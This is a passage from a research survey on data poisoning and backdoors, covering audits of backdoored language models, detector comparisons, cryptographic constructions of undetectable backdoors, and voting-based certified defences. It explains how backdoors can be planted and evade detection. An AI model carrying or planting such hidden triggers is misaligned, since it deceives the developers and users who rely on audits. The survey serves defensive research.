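They audited models with a general preference for Ronald Reagan, as well as backdoored models that favoured Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The table shows how often the judge thought something was off:

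| Model | Preference: direct questions | Preference: prefill | Backdoor: direct questions | Backdoor: prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | – | 20% | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | – | 10% | – |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Clean Gemma 3 | 30% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

When a model had the preference all the time, asking it direct questions always showed that something had changed, but rarely showed what. The judge's explanation mentioned Reagan in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30% of those of Gemma 3, and none of those of the other two models.

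When the poisoned behaviour depended on a trigger, direct questions worked only on Gemma 3, and even there the judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. This is expected, because none of the four questions contains the trigger. The auditor would have to bring up Reagan and then ask about religion, and would have no reason to try that combination.

The auditor Petri hardly distinguished poisoned models from the clean one. With its standard instructions, it gave the clean model 6.4 out of 10 for behaviour that needed attention, and the models with the Reagan preference between 6.2 and 7.8. When Draganov and colleagues told it to look for backdoors, it gave the clean model 4.8 on the same measure and the backdoored models between 2.3 and 5.2. An auditor asked to find suspicious behaviour may report it in any model, including a clean one.

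These figures are rough. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each comes from about ten audits. The only clean model in the comparison was Gemma 3, so a difference between it and GPT-4.1 could be partly due to the models themselves rather than the poisoning.

### What a developer could run today

| Method | Access needed | Assumption about the trigger | Largest model tested | Errors | Cost |
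|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and some clean images | Small, and works on all classes | Image classifiers | Can't flag a two-class model; can miss large triggers | One search per class |
| Weight analysis in TrojAI | Weights and reference models | Resembles those in the reference models | Up to 9 billion parameters in the programme | Much worse on large models | Quick to run, but needs many trained models |
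| Activation probes | Activations | Present in the tested input | 8 billion in *LLM Forensics* | AUROC above 99% on sleeper agents | One pass through the model per input |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | A fixed phrase that the model has memorised | 14 billion | Missed 5 of 41 and 1 of 6; no false alarms on 13 clean models | 510 short outputs, then scoring; no training |
| Thota and Nilizadeh's test | Queries | No trigger | 13 billion | None reported in the standard tests | Many summaries of altered documents |
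| Direct questions | Queries | No trigger | GPT-4.1, size not public | Flagged 100% of audits with a constant preference and 30% of clean ones | Four questions and a judge |

The leaking step is a good place to start when testing a downloaded language model. Generating a few hundred short outputs takes little compute, and a developer can read the most common strings without special software. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention releasing the scanner's code, so the developer may have to build the ranking step from the paper.

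Asking the model direct questions also takes little effort, and the answers are more informative if the developer asks a trusted model the same questions. A company that fine-tunes a model itself can keep a copy from before the fine-tuning and compare the two sets of answers. The comparison would reveal a preference introduced by the fine-tuning, but not one that was already in the downloaded model. If a model is available only through a web service, the developer may only be able to ask it questions and make small changes to the input.

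Several kinds of poisoning would probably pass all of these tests. An attack on a single target has no trigger to reconstruct, so the tester would have to try that exact input. A trigger based on meaning or circumstances may never show up as a repeated string. A backdoor planted with very few samples may not leak, and one that changes answers only slightly barely changes the entropy and similarity scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite an experiment on sleeper agents in which training the models against their observed bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

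## What can be proved about detecting or tolerating poison

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no audit can catch every backdoor in every kind of model, but their proof assumes an attacker with more control over training than a data poisoner has. Better audits may still catch backdoors that today's audits miss.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

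In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns a model that is as accurate as an honestly trained one, but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can find a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, that flips the decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one without the key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model, which rules out trying every possible key.

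Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the model, which reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check determines the output. Finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original would mean forging a signature, so a tester who can only send queries has no realistic chance of finding one. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A tester with the weights might still notice the signature check, because this construction is not designed to hide it.

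The second construction is secure even against a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only a narrow family of models. One of them predicts the class from

the sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that stay fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker picks the gᵢ so that adding the secret key to any x shifts every gᵢ · x by about a half, plus some whole number. That shift flips the sign of each cosine, so the whole sum changes sign and the prediction switches. Distinguishing these gᵢ from honest random numbers is as hard as certain lattice problems, on which cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

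Neither attack depends on poisoned samples. The first attacker alters the finished model, and the second follows the prescribed training procedure on clean data but rigs the random numbers. Someone who can only add samples to a dataset couldn't do either. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable, citing the success of spectral signatures. Later attacks have made that method less effective, so their view is less reassuring than it was in 2022. The researchers also left open whether the second kind of backdoor would survive in ordinary neural networks, where training changes the initial random numbers.

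### What poisoned labels can't hide

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The result applies when the attacker's secret rule for which inputs count as triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the training samples. If training on those samples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers.

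Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86–94% accuracy after training on 10,000 triggered examples, and the defender's models learned it with 85–93% accuracy. Both sets of models stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing when the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers.

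The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a tester usually lacks before deployment. Kaneko says the result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. The proof also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret key, or a supplier who edits the weights, which remains a risk for a company that downloads a model. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic backdoors directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

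### Triggers that look like natural features

Detection can also fail without any cryptography. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the model more likely to answer "cat".

Exactly the same images could form a clean dataset if the cats' owners had put the hats on. A detector that uses only the data gets the same input in both cases and must give the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. Clean data can also contain working triggers. For example, adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a normally trained model classify it as "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained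 on clean data.

This argument doesn't apply to a developer who has other evidence, such as a record of who supplied the hat pictures. Without such evidence, a detector must assume something about the attack or the clean data. For instance, spectral signatures assume that poisoned samples have unusual representations, and Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as

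s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

where g(k) is the model's average score for the labelled class on samples with the feature, when exactly k other samples with that feature are in its training set. Strength is therefore the effect of adding one more such sample. A successful backdoor must raise this score from low to high as the poisoned samples accumulate, so its strength has to be large at some point. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's.

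They estimate these effects with datamodels, the formulas fitted to many training runs on random subsets. They prove that if the trigger is stronger than every other feature with equally many samples, and the datamodels are accurate enough, the poison is exactly the group of samples whose members most increase the model's scores on one another, compared with the effect of samples outside the group. Finding that group exactly would take too long and requires knowing how many samples are poisoned, so they use an approximate search that the proof doesn't cover.

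The search worked well in eight experiments on CIFAR-10. Before the defence, the models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. After the researchers removed the most suspicious 10% of the data (20% in one experiment) and retrained the models, they classified 83–85% correctly. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two to three percentage points.

However, the assumption failed at first in one experiment. The random subsets contained so much poison that adding another poisoned image changed nothing, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets fixed the problem, but the researchers diagnosed it by looking at images they knew to be poisoned. Each experiment also required training 100,000 models. On a clean dataset, the same procedure would still delete samples, probably those that share a strong natural feature.

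### Outvoting the poison

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned samples without identifying them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one submodel on each, and lets the submodels vote on every input. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part based only on its content, so adding or removing one sample affects only one submodel.

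Suppose 240 submodels vote 150 to 90 for class A over class B. In the worst case, one inserted or removed sample makes one submodel switch from A to B. A loses a vote and B gains one, so the gap of 60 shrinks by two:

| Samples inserted or removed | Votes for A | Votes for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| 1 | 149 | 91 | 58 |
| 29 | 121 | 119 | 2 |
| 30 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 31 | 119 | 121 | −2 |

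The prediction is certain to withstand 29 changes, or 30 if the rule for breaking ties favours A. In general, the guaranteed number is

(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) ÷ 2, rounded down,

where t is 0 if the winner wins ties and 1 if it doesn't. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and inserts a new one, possibly in a different part. The same vote therefore withstands only 14 or 15 altered samples.

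The guarantee applies even if the dataset is already poisoned. If the dataset contains at most 29 inserted samples, submodels trained without them would also have chosen A. The prediction may still be wrong, but not because of those samples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers inputs with a trigger, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool submodels trained on clean data. But each guarantee covers only one input. Counting votes on clean test inputs before deployment guarantees nothing about the same inputs with a trigger added, so the developer has to count the votes again for each input the system receives.

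### The cost in accuracy

More submodels make a larger gap possible, but each one learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on three image datasets. The last column gives the number of inserted or removed samples at which half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Submodels | Average accuracy of one submodel | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
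|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Khaddaj and colleagues' undefended models were about 87% accurate on CIFAR-10, though they used a different network. Voting with 50 submodels is much less accurate but comes with a guarantee against nine changes. The Narcissus backdoor in Gao and colleagues' tests altered 25 images, which counts as 50 changes, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, although a vote might still defeat such an attack.

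The guarantees are much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. The developer can then trust the images and use all of them, without labels, to teach every submodel useful representations. With 1,000 submodels, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) tightens the earlier guarantees by using each sample in several submodels, in a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting among submodels that learn from as few samples as possible is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Most further progress would then have to come from models that need less data.

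The worst-case assumption that one changed label can switch a submodel's vote is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each submodel can withstand. If ten submodels vote 8 to 2 and the winner also wins ties, an attacker has to switch four votes to change the result. If each vote takes at least 20 changed labels to switch, the ensemble withstands 79 changed labels instead of three. On CIFAR-10, the paper's method with ten submodels withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels in the median case than the standard method with 1,000. The main results are for infinitely wide networks, an idealisation that makes the calculation manageable, so they may not hold for ordinary networks.

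Splitting the data is harder when the samples are linked. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that, for models trained on networks of connected items, simple splitting into more than about 30 parts made the vote less accurate than a model that ignored the connections. An improved method restored accuracy to about 70–80%. But when the attacker could change both labels and connections, the improved method gave hardly any useful guarantee against even one change.

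### Guarantees for language models

A language model generates each token of its answer based on the ones before it, so a guarantee for one vote doesn't cover the whole answer. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the submodels vote on each token in turn and define two guarantees. Stability means the poison can't change any token in the answer, and validity means it can't make the model produce a particular harmful output.

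Validity can be much easier to guarantee. In the vote of 150 to 90, switching 31 votes is always enough to make A lose. But if the harmful output is a third option with no votes, the attacker has to switch about 80 votes to make it win, because it has to get more votes than both A and B.

Ghitu and Wicker tested this on a model with 1 billion parameters that chooses which software tool to use for a request. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 submodels. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the chosen tool. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The main comparison doesn't include a single model fine-tuned on all the examples, which would show how much splitting the data reduces accuracy. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared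 with 0.3 seconds for one model, although running the submodels in parallel would remove most of the delay.

Guarantees for free-form answers were much weaker. With 20 submodels trained on human preferences between answers, standard voting guaranteed about the first six tokens against one changed example, and less than one token on average against nine. In a separate test, the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the guarantee covers. Voting still reduced the attack's success rate in every case, for example from 48.9% to 5.7%.

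These guarantees cover only the data used after pretraining. The submodels all start from the same pretrained model, so they would all inherit any backdoor in it. Extending the method to pretraining looks impractical, because withstanding Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 submodels, even if the submodels all agreed. Dividing the largest dataset in those experiments among 500 models would leave each with about 520 million tokens instead of 260 billion.

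### What this means for choosing a detector

The impossibility results rule out a universal detector under specific conditions. Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs apply when the attacker controls the model or its random numbers and the cryptographic assumptions hold. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument applies when the detector sees only the data and assumes nothing about the attack. Neither result rules out a detector that works well against a specified kind of attack, such as small triggers or memorised phrases.

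These results mean that a developer should ask which attacks a detector is designed for, and that some risks need a response other than detection. A company that outsources training could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the trainer used them correctly, though such proofs currently take far more computation than the training. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest averaging a model's outputs over several noisy copies of each input, which can disable a backdoor without detecting it. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, and too much noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.
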